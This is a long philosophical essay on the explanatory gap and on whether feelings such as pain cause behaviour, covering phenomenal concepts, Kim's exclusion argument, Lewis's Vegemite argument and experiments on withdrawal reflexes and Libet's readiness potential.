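Chalmers also tests the idea that a concept can contain the state it is about. He asks us to imagine an engineer designing a system that can embed one of its own neural states, N, in a thought of the form "that state: N". From the engineer's point of view, replacing N with a silicon state that does the same job should not change what the system knows, so the system seems to have no access to what N is like in itself. But Mary's knowledge would change if seeing red felt different. Stipulating that N is a feeling would fix the design only by assuming what needed explaining.

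Papineau gives the fullest physicalist answer, accepting both of Chalmers's alternatives. If a thought about pain contains a pain, we can conceive of a zombie without that pain when we think of the pain as a feeling, but not when we think of it as a brain state. In both cases we are thinking about the same thing, and the way we think about it doesn't change what it explains.

Papineau explains the new gap the same way as the old one. Thinking about neurons doesn't bring on a pain, so a description of someone's neurons seems to leave out the pain in their thought. Chalmers had objected that such explanations would be circular or never end, and Papineau replied that he was "happy to go on as long as he is".

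Papineau says that any physical duplicate of us would necessarily be conscious and would know what we know. On his view, a zombie that lacks this knowledge is impossible, so imagining one doesn't show that the physical account omits anything.

Silicon zombies are a harder case for Papineau. They would work just as we do but have chips in place of neurons, and a physicalist may have to allow that such beings could exist and feel nothing. Papineau suspects that they would have feelings, but supposes for the sake of argument that they wouldn't. He then says that their concepts would pick out silicon states just as ours pick out feelings, and that silicon philosophers could fairly point out that humans lack those states. Chalmers had already rejected this idea, saying that when we conceive of zombies, we conceive of beings with a much poorer inner life than ours, not a different but equally rich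 one.

Balog concludes that the dilemma gives no new reason to reject physicalism, because it relies on the same kind of intuition as the original zombie argument. She also thinks that her own strategy gives dualists no compelling reason to change their minds, and that neither side can win by abstract reasoning alone. This seems right. Papineau's answer shows that a physicalist can hold a consistent position, but it assumes that physical duplicates of us would have feelings, which a dualist denies. Chalmers claimed in his paper only that the strategy gives physicalism no support, not that physicalism is false, and his argument still has force against someone who hasn't already taken a side.

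### What pain science explains

In *Closing the Gap on Pain* (2004), the philosopher Polger and the pain researcher Sufka hoped to make progress with more neuroscience. They accept that an answer to Levine must show that pain and its brain process necessarily occur together. They argue that an identity would show this, since nothing can exist without itself. They also argue that scientists can justify an identity by matching the structure of pain with the structure of the nervous system in enough detail, within a wider theory. They think pain research already justifies concluding that sensations are brain processes.

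Their best example is a stubbed toe, which produces a sharp, well-located pain and then a dull, spreading one. The sharp pain comes from A-delta nerve fibres, which carry signals faster because they are thicker and have an insulating sheath. The dull pain comes from C-fibres, which are thin and have no sheath. Other features of pain also match features of the nervous system. Neighbouring patches of skin connect to neighbouring places in the brain's maps of the body, which helps to explain why a pain seems to be in the toe. After prolonged injury, some of the fibres that normally carry touch start to behave like pain fibres, apparently making a light touch hurt.

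Even the unpleasantness of pain seems to have its own place in the brain. In one experiment that Polger and Sufka describe, people put a hand in hot water while hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant the pain was but not how intense. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, varied with the unpleasantness. When suggestion changed the intensity instead, the strongest change was in the primary somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body.

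They also describe a 57-year-old man whose stroke damaged the parts of this cortex and a neighbouring area that map the left hand. A laser pulse on his left foot caused ordinary pain that he could locate. A pulse three times as strong on his left hand caused no pain sensation, but he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder and wanted to avoid it. He couldn't describe its quality, location or intensity.

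These findings explain why one pain differs from another. The toe hurts sharply at first and dully a moment later because signals in A-delta fibres arrive before signals in C-fibres. The findings also explain how the stroke patient could find a feeling unpleasant without being able to say where it was. But the explanation of the toe assumes that A-delta activity leads to a sharp feeling and C-fibre activity to a dull one. Someone can still ask why it isn't the other way round, or why either leads to any feeling.

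Polger and Sufka reply that a good enough background theory would end such questions. Nobody who accepts the atomic theory still wonders whether gold is the element with atomic number 79, because the theory sets out what it takes to be an element. Chemists could likewise be sure that uranium was some kind of atom before they knew its atomic number. But Polger and Sufka concede that neuroscience has no comparable general theory yet. They offer evolutionary theory as part of the background, but admit that it doesn't by itself imply any identity between feelings and brain processes. A dualist who believes in psychophysical laws would expect to find all the same matches between them. This problem had led Smart to appeal to simplicity.

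Detailed matching can still narrow the gap. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, whom Polger and Sufka quote, thought that some residue would always escape explanation but would shrink as researchers explained more of the relations among feelings. This is plausible for swapped feelings, since each further difference between sharp and dull pains that researchers match to a difference in the nerves makes it harder to imagine the two changing places unnoticed. But detailed matching doesn't make zombies any harder to conceive, and neither do the doubts about swapped colours.

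### Explanations without mechanisms

Polger and Sufka look for a mechanism, meaning a set of parts whose operations together produce the thing to be explained. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, agree that scientists should explain what experience is like but doubt that the explanation has to be a mechanism. They want to avoid reducing experience to the physical, so they are not defending physicalism.

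Signorelli and colleagues mainly target integrated information theory, which matches each experience with a structure of causes and effects within a physical system. Its supporters also say that experience is more fundamental than anything physical. Signorelli and colleagues think these claims conflict. Explanation has a direction, as when a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. In successful scientific identities, such as water and H2O, the side that explains also describes the deeper nature of the thing. If experience is the more fundamental side, the theory explains it in the wrong direction.

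This point also bears on Papineau's comparison with names. Learning that water is H2O reveals what kind of thing water is, while learning that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens reveals nothing similar about Twain. Physicalists hope that identifying pain with a brain process will be like identifying water with H2O, so the comparison with names can't by itself show that the identity leaves nothing to explain.

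As an alternative, Signorelli and colleagues suggest explaining experience by constraints, just as the rules of football explain a game without describing the players' muscles. They would carefully interview many people to find structures common to their experiences, state these structures mathematically, and let findings about experience and findings about the brain constrain each other.

Their clearest example of an explanation without a mechanism comes from an old puzzle about the seven bridges of Königsberg. The mathematician Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could cross all seven without crossing one twice. A walker who crosses each bridge once has to leave every piece of land as often as they enter it, except where the walk starts and ends. So at most two pieces of land can have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did.

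Euler's proof would pass Levine's test of a complete explanation, because someone who understands it can't conceive of the walk it rules out. So Signorelli and colleagues are right that an explanation can meet Levine's demand without giving a mechanism. But they have no comparable proof for any feeling, so they haven't explained why a burn hurts. They accept that explanations of their kind are partial and amount to rigorous descriptions, much as the rules of football describe the game without explaining why it exists.

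### Where Levine ended up

Levine was not persuaded by the appeal to phenomenal concepts. According to Closer To Truth, he argued in 2007 that the close relation between a phenomenal concept and its feeling is exactly what physicalists need to explain. Balog reports his objection to accounts like hers, that a feeling's physical presence in a thought can't explain its presence to the thinker's mind. Potassium ions, for example, are also physically present in the brain activity that makes up a thought, and nobody is aware of them by thinking. In *The Explanatory Gap* (2009), Levine more cautiously called it unclear whether materialists could explain the special access that these concepts give us.

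By 2019, according to Closer To Truth, he had written that he "strongly incline[s]" to strong emergentism, the view that feelings arise under basic psychophysical laws. He thinks physical and computational mechanisms can explain much of the structure of experience, such as which colours look alike, but not why a given brain state goes with redness rather than greenness. That may be a brute fact.

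In 1983 he had found brute facts of this kind odd. Strong emergentism also brings back the problem about behaviour that had kept him a physicalist, and Closer To Truth reports that he recognises this.

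## The reverse question: what is left for feelings to cause?

Levine's problem about behaviour arises for anyone who thinks that feelings are something more than brain activity. If nerve cells are enough to get the cook's hand under the tap, there seems to be nothing left for the pain to cause. Philosophers have turned this into an argument that feelings never cause behaviour. Some accept the conclusion, while others find it so implausible that they think one of the premises must be false.

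### Three premises and a diagram

The argument runs as follows:

1. Sufficiency: every bodily movement has a sufficient cause in the activity of nerve cells.
2. Distinctness: a feeling, or the way it feels, is something other than that activity.
3. No doubling: bodily movements do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, feelings do not cause bodily movements.

Sufficiency applies causal closure to the body. A dualist who follows Descartes has to reject both Sufficiency and the physical account of motion, according to which the pineal gland changes shape only if a physical force acts on it.

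The no-doubling premise allows exceptions. Caesar's attackers stabbed him repeatedly, and more than one of the wounds was probably enough to kill him. But it would be strange if every wince and every trip to the tap had two sufficient causes, one neural and one felt, that always occurred together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this wouldn't satisfy people who believe that pain makes a difference, because the cook would have gone to the tap without the pain. Nor could anyone have evidence for the felt cause, since the neural one would already account for everything the cook did.

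Anyone who accepts all three premises is left with the epiphenomenalist's picture:

```
M
↑
P1  →  P2  →  P3  →  ...
```

P1 is the brain activity that follows the burn, M is the pain, and P2 and P3 are later brain events on the way to the tap. No arrow leaves M, so the pain causes nothing in this diagram. If only P1 ever causes M and P2, the pain always comes with P2, so people easily take the pain to be the cause of P2.

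An interactionist dualist would delete the arrow from P1 to P2 and draw one from M to P2. P1 would still be enough to bring about P2, but only by way of the pain. So the argument works only if Sufficiency means that nerve activity produces the movement without a feeling in between. Neuroscientists have found only physical influences passing from one nerve cell to another. This is good evidence that no feeling comes in between, but not proof, because nobody has traced every step between a burn and the walk to the tap.

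The philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell, in *Consciousness does not cause your actions*, accepts the conclusion. She holds that physical things have complete physical explanations and that consciousness isn't physical. On her view, the hopping and wailing of someone who stubs a toe is no harder to explain physically than thunder, or a car stopping when the driver brakes. She agrees that people feel hungry before they order a falafel wrap, but she denies that the feeling influences the order. To illustrate why dualists think consciousness is something more than the physical, she says no arrangement of Lego pieces would become a feeling of pain, though it might produce one as a new thing. The example relies on the same intuition as Levine's gap. A physicalist who thinks the gap lies only in our understanding can share that intuition and still reject Distinctness.

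### Why feel, if doing is enough?

One can also ask the reverse question without being a dualist. In *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replied to a correspondent who thought that a person takes a hand out of the fire because it hurts. Harnad agreed that the natural explanation is that injury causes pain and pain causes withdrawal. But survival required only the withdrawal, so the pain looks like an extra step. He asked why people feel and then do, instead of just doing.

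He compared withdrawing a hand with growing wings, the beating of the heart and the widening of the pupils. All of these help animals survive, and nobody thinks an animal has to feel like growing wings to grow them. He made the same point about learning. When food makes people ill, it changes what they are inclined to eat, and it isn't obvious why that change should involve a bad feeling. Simple robots can already learn to withdraw a damaged limb, and he thought they were as unlikely to feel as a toaster.

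The robots show that something can withdraw a limb without feeling anything, but it doesn't follow that feelings play no part when people do it. Braddock borrows an example from Block in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*. Some mousetraps work without springs, but it would be silly to conclude that the springs do nothing in the mousetraps that have them.

Harnad counts himself a physicalist and says only that nobody can explain how or why we feel. He doesn't need to claim that feelings cause nothing, and a 2018 post of his is titled *True or False, "Epiphenomenalism" Is Empty*. He therefore challenges anyone who thinks the usefulness of pain is obvious to say what the hurting adds to detecting the damage and responding to it.

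Coleman (2024), in *An Argument for Unconscious Mental Qualities*, raises a similar difficulty using restless legs syndrome, in which a sensation between an itch and a pain builds up in the leg until the person moves it. The legs also move during dreamless sleep, when the person presumably feels nothing, and researchers assume that the same brain circuit is responsible day and night. If something unfelt is enough to move the legs during sleep, the feeling seems to play no part in moving them when the person is awake.

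Coleman thinks we must either accept this or suppose that the unpleasant quality is also present at night, though the sleeper isn't conscious of it. He prefers the second option because he finds it too hard to accept that feelings don't cause behaviour. But a shared circuit needn't be the whole cause in both cases. Waking sufferers also get up and walk around to relieve the feeling, and the feeling could help cause that even if it plays no part in a twitch during sleep.

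### Kim's exclusion argument

It may seem that only dualists have a problem here. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that many physicalists have it too.

These physicalists are influenced by cases like Levine's aliens with their D-valves. If pain were the same property as both C-fibre firing and D-valve opening, those two would be the same property, which they aren't. So these physicalists say that pain is a distinct property, which C-fibre firing realises in humans and something else realises in other creatures. Supporters of this position, called nonreductive physicalism, also hold that the physical facts fix the mental ones.

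Kim applied the same reasoning to the cook's pain. Let N be the neural activity that realises the pain. N is enough to send the cook to the tap, and the pain is a different property from N. An event has only one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases like Caesar's death, so N excludes the pain from causing anything. The online notes *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* reproduce a 1991 passage in which Kim asked: if every physical event has a physical cause, how "is a mental cause also possible?"

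Loosening the tie between pain and the brain doesn't help. Metapsychology's review of Kim's 1998 book, *Mind in a Physical World*, explains the dilemma he presented. If physical facts don't fix mental ones, a mental event that affects the body acts on the physical world from outside, which violates causal closure. If they do, the physical base is already enough to cause the effect. Saying that pain causes only other mental states, such as a fear of stoves, doesn't help either. That fear has its own neural base, so the pain could produce it only by producing that base, and N is already enough to do that.

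Kim thought reductionism was the way out. In a passage that Liu (2001) quotes, he wrote that the only solution seems to be to discard "or at least moderate" the claim that mental properties are distinct from physical ones. This is easier for beliefs and desires, which we largely understand by what they do, than for felt qualities such as pains and itches, which Kim recognised as the hard case.

Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asked whether the argument proves too much. The firing of a nerve cell depends on molecules, which depend on more basic particles. If N leaves nothing for pain to cause, the particles seem to leave nothing for N to cause, and then nerve cells don't move the hand either. One could answer that a nerve cell's firing just is many particles moving in a certain way, so the two aren't competing causes. An identity theorist says the same about pain, so someone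 who accepts the answer for nerve cells needs a reason to refuse it for pain.

### Lewis's Vegemite argument

David Lewis argued that the threat of epiphenomenalism doesn't depend on causal closure. He made the argument in a 1981 talk that became Lewis (1988), *What Experience Teaches*, replying to Jackson's claim that Mary learns something new when she first sees red. She allegedly learns phenomenal information, which is information about what an experience is like that no science lesson could give her.

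Lewis thought of information as ruling out possibilities. If tasting Vegemite, a yeast spread, gives a person phenomenal information, the taste must rule out possibilities that all of science leaves open. Call two of them V1 and V2. Tasting Vegemite also has physical effects. Suppose that one of these effects, P1, leads the taster to push the toast away.

The fact that Vegemite causes P1 is physical information, so it can't settle whether the taste is V1 or V2. It must be possible for the taste to be V1, with a law L1 linking V1 to P1, and also possible for it to be V2, with a different law L2 linking V2 to P1. Everything physical is the same in both cases, including what happens to the toast. So whether the taste is V1 or V2 makes no difference to anything physical.

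The argument applies even to dualists who believe that feelings affect the brain in violation of physical law, and also to anyone who says that feelings are physical events but that phenomenal information about them exists. Lewis took epiphenomenalism to be false and concluded that there is no phenomenal information. He thought that if there were, what experience teaches could not help explain "the movements of the pens of philosophers" who write about it, a phrase quoted in *What Physicalism Doesn't Teach* (Rising, 2002).

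But if V1 is the actual taste and L1 is the actual law, V1 may be what makes the taster push the toast away. V2 could have had the same effect under other laws, but that doesn't mean V1 has no effect, just as the existence of springless mousetraps doesn't mean springs do nothing in the traps that have them. The argument does show that nobody could work out from the physical effects which taste it was.

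The philosopher Denis Robinson pointed out that the same reasoning applies to quarks. Physics describes how quarks relate to other things, not what they are like in themselves. So we can imagine a quark with a different inner nature, and different laws to match, without any change to physics. If Lewis's reasoning is sound, the inner nature of a quark has no effects. Some philosophers may accept this, or deny that quarks have an inner nature. Others will take it as a reason to doubt that the Vegemite argument shows that tastes have no effects.

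Lewis also had to explain what people gain when they first taste Vegemite. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he said that they gain abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it and predicting whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He compared this to a device that stores facts and also makes templates of the patterns it meets. The device might already hold a full description of a pattern, so when it meets the pattern and makes a template, it gains an ability but no new fact.

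Some philosophers object that knowing how to do something is itself a way of knowing facts, which would reintroduce phenomenal information. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, thinks Lewis can answer them.

### If the feeling is the neural cause

The simplest reply to the original argument is to deny Distinctness, as the identity theory does. If the cook's pain is N, the question of doubling doesn't arise.

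Stoljar explains that Lewis argued for this by taking an experience to be whatever inner state fills a certain functional role, so if scientists find that a brain state fills that role, that brain state is the experience. Lewis thought this also explained how pain feels, because he took being in pain and feeling pain to be the same thing. In his view, anyone who denies that causal role bears on how pain feels needs independent grounds for denying that it bears on whether a state is pain.

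One can therefore turn the argument that feelings don't cause behaviour into an argument for physicalism. Sufficiency, Distinctness and No doubling can't all be true if feelings cause behaviour. Yetter-Chappell keeps all three and gives up the everyday belief that hunger sends people to the food truck, while Lewis keeps that belief and gives up Distinctness. Since the logic is the same, the choice depends on whether a person has more reason to believe Distinctness or that feelings cause behaviour.

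Coleman thinks the belief that feelings prompt behaviour is about as certain as anything in science or philosophy, barring very strong evidence against it. He notes that people who deny it in a seminar still keep their elbows off hotplates to avoid pain. But an epiphenomenalist would expect the same behaviour, because the brain activity that comes with pain would keep their elbows away. The avoidance is therefore no evidence either way, though the intuition that feelings matter has some weight.

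The philosopher Donald Davidson held that each mental event is a physical event but that no strict laws link kinds of mental event to kinds of physical event. Many critics objected that an event would then have its effects through its physical properties alone, so its mental properties would cause nothing. To avoid this objection, a physicalist has to say that hurting itself is a physical property, not just that each pain is a physical event.

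Lewis accepted that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in Martians. This keeps pain identical to a physical state in each species, but it means that human and Martian pain may have little in common besides their causes and effects.

Levine's gap also remains. If we can't see why N hurts, we can't see how the hurting itself makes anyone go to the tap. This limits our understanding, but it isn't evidence that pain does nothing, because if pain is N, it has N's effects whether or not anyone understands how.

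### Mouse tails, shared powers and difference-making

Nonreductive physicalists want to say that pain is distinct from N but still causes things. They usually deny that pain and N compete to be the cause, as two stab wounds might when someone dies.

The philosophers Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober started from a case in which biologists can show that an apparent cause has no effect. Mice with long tails tend to have offspring with long tails. To test whether the parents' tails are a cause, biologists can cut them off without changing the parents' genes. The offspring's tails are no shorter, so the parents' genes are responsible, not their tails.

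A similar test for pain would remove the pain and leave N in place. Shapiro and Sober argued that this is impossible, even in principle, because N realises the pain. So it makes no sense to complain that pain adds nothing to what N does, since the missing effect would appear only if N could occur without the pain.

Shapiro and Sober were challenging an assumption behind Kim's argument. Baltimore (2010) calls this assumption the piggyback principle in *Defending the piggyback principle against Shapiro and Sober's empirical approach*. It says that a property with no causal powers beyond those of its physical base isn't a cause unless it is identical with the base. Baltimore replied that there are other kinds of reason to deny that mental events have effects, besides the kind the mice provide.

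The philosopher Michael Baumgartner made a sharper objection to Shapiro and Sober, who rely on the idea that we discover causes by changing one thing while holding others fixed. If we can't change pain while holding N fixed, then by this standard it makes no more sense to say that pain is a cause than to say that it isn't. James Woodward, who developed this account of causation, has defended it against Baumgartner. Still, rebutting an argument that pain has no effects doesn't show that it has any.

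The mouse-tail reply doesn't help dualists either. If psychophysical laws link N to pain, then N and pain are separate things, and it is at least coherent to suppose that pain could occur without N's further effects, or N without pain. The pain is then in the same position as the tail, although nobody can remove it the way one can cut off a tail.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker tried to show what pain itself could contribute. He proposed that a mental property has some, but not all, of the causal powers of the physical property that realises it. Human C-fibre firing and the opening of a D-valve would register differently on an electrode, and the powers to produce those different readings belong to the physical states alone. Both states can also make their owner want relief, and that shared power belongs to pain. If so, it is reasonable to say that the cook went to the tap because of the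 pain, and that it didn't matter whether fibres or valves were involved. Pain and N don't compete as causes, because pain's powers are some of N's powers.

Kim objected that Shoemaker's proposal assumes pain has causal powers, which was the point at issue. It also suits beliefs better than feelings. If Block's nation of China could have the functional organisation of a person in pain and feel nothing, it would have all the powers that Shoemaker assigns to pain. The felt quality would still seem to play no part in explaining pain's effects.

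Others say that Kim relies on the wrong idea of causation. If causing means producing, as a push produces a movement, then once N has produced the cook's movement, there may be nothing left for pain to produce. If causing means making a difference, both N and pain can be causes, because the cook wouldn't have gone to the tap without the pain. Physicalists can use this idea, provided that neither pain nor N can occur without the other. It helps dualists less, because a falling barometer passes the same test without causing the storm.

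Epiphenomenalists can accept that pain is a cause in this weaker sense and still insist that nerve cells do all the producing. But strict production is a demanding standard even for nerve cells. The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, help to start movements partly by silencing cells that were inhibiting other cells. The silenced cells make a difference to the movement by no longer firing, but they don't produce it in the strict sense.

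### Can pain open an ion channel?

A nerve cell fires when enough of the pores in its membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. In a conference abstract, Brown (2026) argues that there is no known mechanism by which experienced pain directly changes neural activity, and that it is hard to see how there could be one: "Pain cannot open ion channels". She concludes that neural activity is the real cause of behaviour, though she thinks pain has another kind of function.

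Ion channels open when, for example, the voltage across the membrane changes or a chemical binds to them. If pain is something other than these events, Brown has a strong point, and anyone who thinks that feelings cause behaviour needs to explain how they do it. But if the cook's pain is a pattern of activity in many nerve cells, then it routinely opens ion channels, because the pattern includes cells releasing chemicals that open channels in other cells.

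Smart compared sensations to lightning. A physicist can describe how an electrical discharge splits a tree without using the word "lightning", but lightning still splits the tree, because lightning is the discharge. Someone who thought lightning was a separate thing that accompanied the discharge would never find a mechanism by which it reached the wood. Likewise, the lack of a mechanism linking pain to nerve cells is evidence that pain causes nothing only if pain is something other than nerve cells at work. The facts about ion channels support Sufficiency but don't bear on Distinctness.

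Chalmers's zombies might seem to support epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no physical effects. If a world could be physically just like ours but without feelings, everything in it could be explained without mentioning feelings, and the same explanation would work here. Braddock thinks the argument leads to epiphenomenalism, though Chalmers has said that he doesn't describe his view that way and that the causal relevance of experience remains an open question.

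Braddock objects that two claims are easy to confuse. One is that another system, such as a silicon copy of a person, could do everything the person does without feeling anything. The other is that the person's own pain could lose its feel while its effects stayed the same. Only the second implies that the feel does nothing, and Chalmers's examples of silicon copies and the nation of China support only the first. Anyone who grants that a perfect physical duplicate could lack feelings has already granted that feelings make no difference.

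Braddock is right that the zombie argument won't persuade anyone who doubts Distinctness. But he also suggests that people may need consciousness to function as they do. If consciousness is not physical, this suggestion requires him to reject Sufficiency. If it is physical, he has to agree with Lewis that the brain activity is the consciousness.

The strong form of the reverse question asks what feelings do once brain activity has done everything, and therefore assumes that feelings are not brain activity. A physicalist can reject that assumption and still ask a more modest question. Plenty of brain activity controls behaviour without being felt, as when the cook's arm jerks back from the hotplate, and experimenters can try to find out what painful activity makes possible that unfelt activity doesn't.

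## The proposal that feelings explain behaviour instead of causing it

Key and Brown named the reverse question in a 2024 paper and answered that feelings such as pain and hunger explain a creature's behaviour to the creature itself. They reject what they call the causal assumption, the belief most people hold that a cook lets go of a hotplate because it hurts and that a mouse eats cheese because it feels hungry. They see no way for a felt pain to act on nerve cells, and they point to experiments and medical cases in which feeling and behaviour do not occur together. They also reject epiphenomenalism, because conscious feeling uses a lot of energy and they doubt that evolution would have kept it if it had no use.

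Nobody disputes that some behaviour happens without pain. Evidence for Key and Brown's view would have to show that pain also plays no part in slower behaviour, such as the cook's walk to the tap.

### The race between the reflex and the pain

Key and Brown say that people feel the pain of a hotplate only after their hand has moved. They cite a 1983 study in which Campbell and LaMotte measured how quickly people notice the first pain from a stimulus, and a 2023 study of the withdrawal reflex.

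This proposal is plausible for heat on the palm because the pain signals travel slowly. Meyer and Campbell, in *Peripheral Neural Coding of Pain Sensation*, compared people's ratings of brief laser heat with recordings from single nerve fibres in monkeys. Intense heat on hairy skin causes a pricking pain and then a burning one. At the wrist, the pricking pain starts within 400 milliseconds. On the palm, people feel only the burning pain at temperatures below 53°C. The C-fibres that seem to carry this burning pain conducted signals at about 0.8 metres per second, so a signal would need roughly a second to get from a cook's palm to the spinal cord, and most cooks have let go by then. But a hotplate can be much hotter than 53°C, in which case the cook may also feel the faster pricking pain.

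In *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) analysed withdrawal reflexes in forty women, half of whom had fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The women received electric shocks to the sole of one foot while electrodes recorded the activity of a shin muscle. In the 382 cases where the muscle responded and the shock hurt, the response began on average about 96 milliseconds after the shock. In another 63 cases the muscle responded to a shock that the woman rated as not painful.

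Those 63 cases are evidence that the reflex doesn't need pain. But Key and Brown cite the study for the claim that pain comes after the reflex, and Thorell and colleagues didn't time the pain. They found that the earliest reflexes, which researchers usually discard as responses to touch, came with as much pain as later ones.

Some of the same researchers did time pain in a later experiment. Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, found that reflexes began after 91 milliseconds on average. Six participants also pressed a button as soon as they felt pain, which took 259 milliseconds on average. That time includes deciding to press the button and pressing it, so the difference between the two averages overstates the delay between the reflex and the pain. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* divides the time a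 person takes to react to heat into the time for the signal to arrive, for the decision, and for the motor command to produce a movement. By Key and Brown's own figures, this last stage takes about 110 milliseconds. Subtracting it leaves 149 milliseconds. The participants must have felt the pain by then, and may have felt it well before.

The comparison also uses two different strengths of shock. Participants timed their pain at the weakest current that hurt, typically 2 milliamps, but the reflex typically needed 13.5 milliamps, and a stronger shock may hurt sooner. The slowest reflexes began 137 milliseconds after the shock. So the reflex probably came first in most cases, but the experiment can't confirm that order.

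Thorell and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the reflex did not come before the pain, because it took more current to cause the reflex than to cause pain. This doesn't follow either, because a shock strong enough to cause both can still move the leg before it hurts.

The nerve block in the 2024 experiment gives Key and Brown better evidence than the timing does. Thorell and colleagues inflated a pressure cuff around the ankle, which blocked the fastest nerve fibres first. The reflex disappeared in every participant, even at up to twice the original current, but the stronger shocks still hurt, and the pain ratings did not fall significantly. So pain alone doesn't produce the reflex, and the reflex doesn't need pain either, since anaesthetised animals also withdraw their limbs, as *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* points out. Key and Brown are therefore right that pain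 doesn't jerk the cook's hand off the plate, whether the pain or the movement comes first. But this doesn't rule out pain as a cause of the cook's later walk to the tap, when the hand already hurts.

### Pain behaviour without pain, and pain without pain behaviour

*Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved during seizures as if they were in severe pain. They grimaced, twisted, grunted and screamed, but reported no pain. They remained alert and in contact with the people around them, so they probably would have noticed any pain. Electrodes inside the brain recorded seizure activity in and next to the back part of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The activity hardly spread to the regions associated with feeling pain. Hagiwara and colleagues suggested that it set off networks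 that control the movements people make when they are hurt.

These cases show that elaborate pain behaviour, not only reflexes, can occur without pain. They don't show that pain does nothing when someone screams at a burn, just as mousetraps without springs don't show that springs do nothing in the traps that have them. A seizure may set off circuits that normally have a different trigger, and the question is whether pain is normally part of that trigger.

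Researchers often test painkillers by placing a rat on a hot plate and measuring how hot the plate gets before the rat jumps. A drug that makes rats jump later may do nothing for people with chronic pain, and Key and Brown blame this partly on the assumption that pain causes behaviour. They think the drug may have changed only the circuits for jumping. This is a good reason to distrust jumping as a measure of pain, but someone who believes that pain causes a great deal of behaviour can distrust it too, because a rat could jump by reflex.

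In the reverse condition, pain asymbolia, people report pain but don't wince, pull away or become upset. Key and Brown link it to damage to the posterior parietal cortex, near the back of the top of the brain, and treat it as more evidence that pain and behaviour are separate. Other researchers link it to the insula, and they disagree about what the patients feel. A talk abstract published by the Australasian Association of Philosophy (2026) describes three kinds of theory: the pain is disconnected from the usual reactions, patients feel the pain but not as their own, or what they feel isn't really pain. The abstract also warns that philosophers often rely on a study from 1931. In *Pain suffering and the self*, Gerrans (2024) tries to reconcile the theory that the pain has lost its emotional quality with the theory that it no longer seems to be the patient's own, by placing the two losses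 at different levels of the brain's model of the self.

Asymbolia fits the causal assumption well if the pain has lost its unpleasantness, because a pain that isn't unpleasant gives patients no reason to pull away. It is evidence against the assumption only if patients find the pain as unpleasant as anyone else would and still do nothing about it, which nobody has established.

### Urges, movements and Libet's clock

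Key and Brown also rely on studies of the feelings that go with acting, such as wanting to move. In 2009 the neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported the effects of electrically stimulating the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, made patients move their limbs or mouths, but they felt no desire to move and denied that they had moved. Weak stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex made patients want to move, and stronger stimulation convinced them that they had moved, although their muscles had stayed still. In a 2018 study by Desmurget's group, stimulating a nearby part of the parietal cortex stopped hand movements already under way, although the patients had not meant to stop.

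Like the seizure cases, the premotor result shows that people can move without wanting to when something else drives their muscles. The parietal result shows that wanting to move isn't always enough to make someone move, as everyday experience also shows. Neither result rules out that wanting to move sometimes helps cause movement. But the false sense of having moved does support another part of Key and Brown's proposal. It can't have come from the muscles, so the patients may have felt the brain's own prediction of a movement.

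The best-known evidence that actions begin before people want to act comes from the physiologist Benjamin Libet. In 1983 he and his colleagues asked people to watch a spot move round a clock face and flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, called the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. People placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, which was about 350 milliseconds after the build-up began.

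The urge came before the movement, so it could still have caused the movement even if something earlier caused the urge. This is a reason to doubt the common conclusion that the urge comes too late to matter.

Later studies also cast doubt on the timing. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested that the slow build-up is partly a product of averaging. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and in their model a person moves when the drift crosses a threshold. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Since every recording ends with activity near the threshold, the average rises gradually, even though nothing had been decided when the rise began. In this model the decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report feeling the urge to move.

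In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham raised a problem with the other measurement. They played a beep just after people pressed a button and found that the later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. People therefore seem to work out when they felt an urge partly after they have acted. This makes Libet's figure of 350 milliseconds less reliable, but it fits Key and Brown's view that experiences of acting involve inference.

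A 2019 study by Uri Maoz and colleagues is more relevant to slow choices. Participants chose between two charities. In some trials the choice decided which one would receive a large donation, and in others both would receive the same amount whichever the participant chose. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference and was largely missing before the ones that mattered. Libet's result may therefore not apply to choices that people think about and care about, such as a cook's decision about whether a burn needs a doctor.

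### Feelings as inferred causes

Key and Brown call their proposal the "sense making sense" hypothesis, where "sense" refers to feelings and "making sense" to explaining. They took the idea from Huxley, the epiphenomenalist, who wrote that the feeling of willing an action is "the symbol of that state of the brain" which causes the action. Key and Brown apply this to pain and hunger. An unconscious brain process causes both the behaviour and the feeling, and the feeling stands for that process. Because the feeling and the behaviour occur together, people mistake the feeling for the cause of the behaviour.

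An explanation is normally something a person can put into words, and a pain isn't. Key and Brown reply that not all knowledge consists of statements. They draw on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance, the direct awareness people have of something they are experiencing. In their view, the cook's pain is already a way of being aware of what is causing the behaviour, not a feeling that leads to an explanation afterwards.

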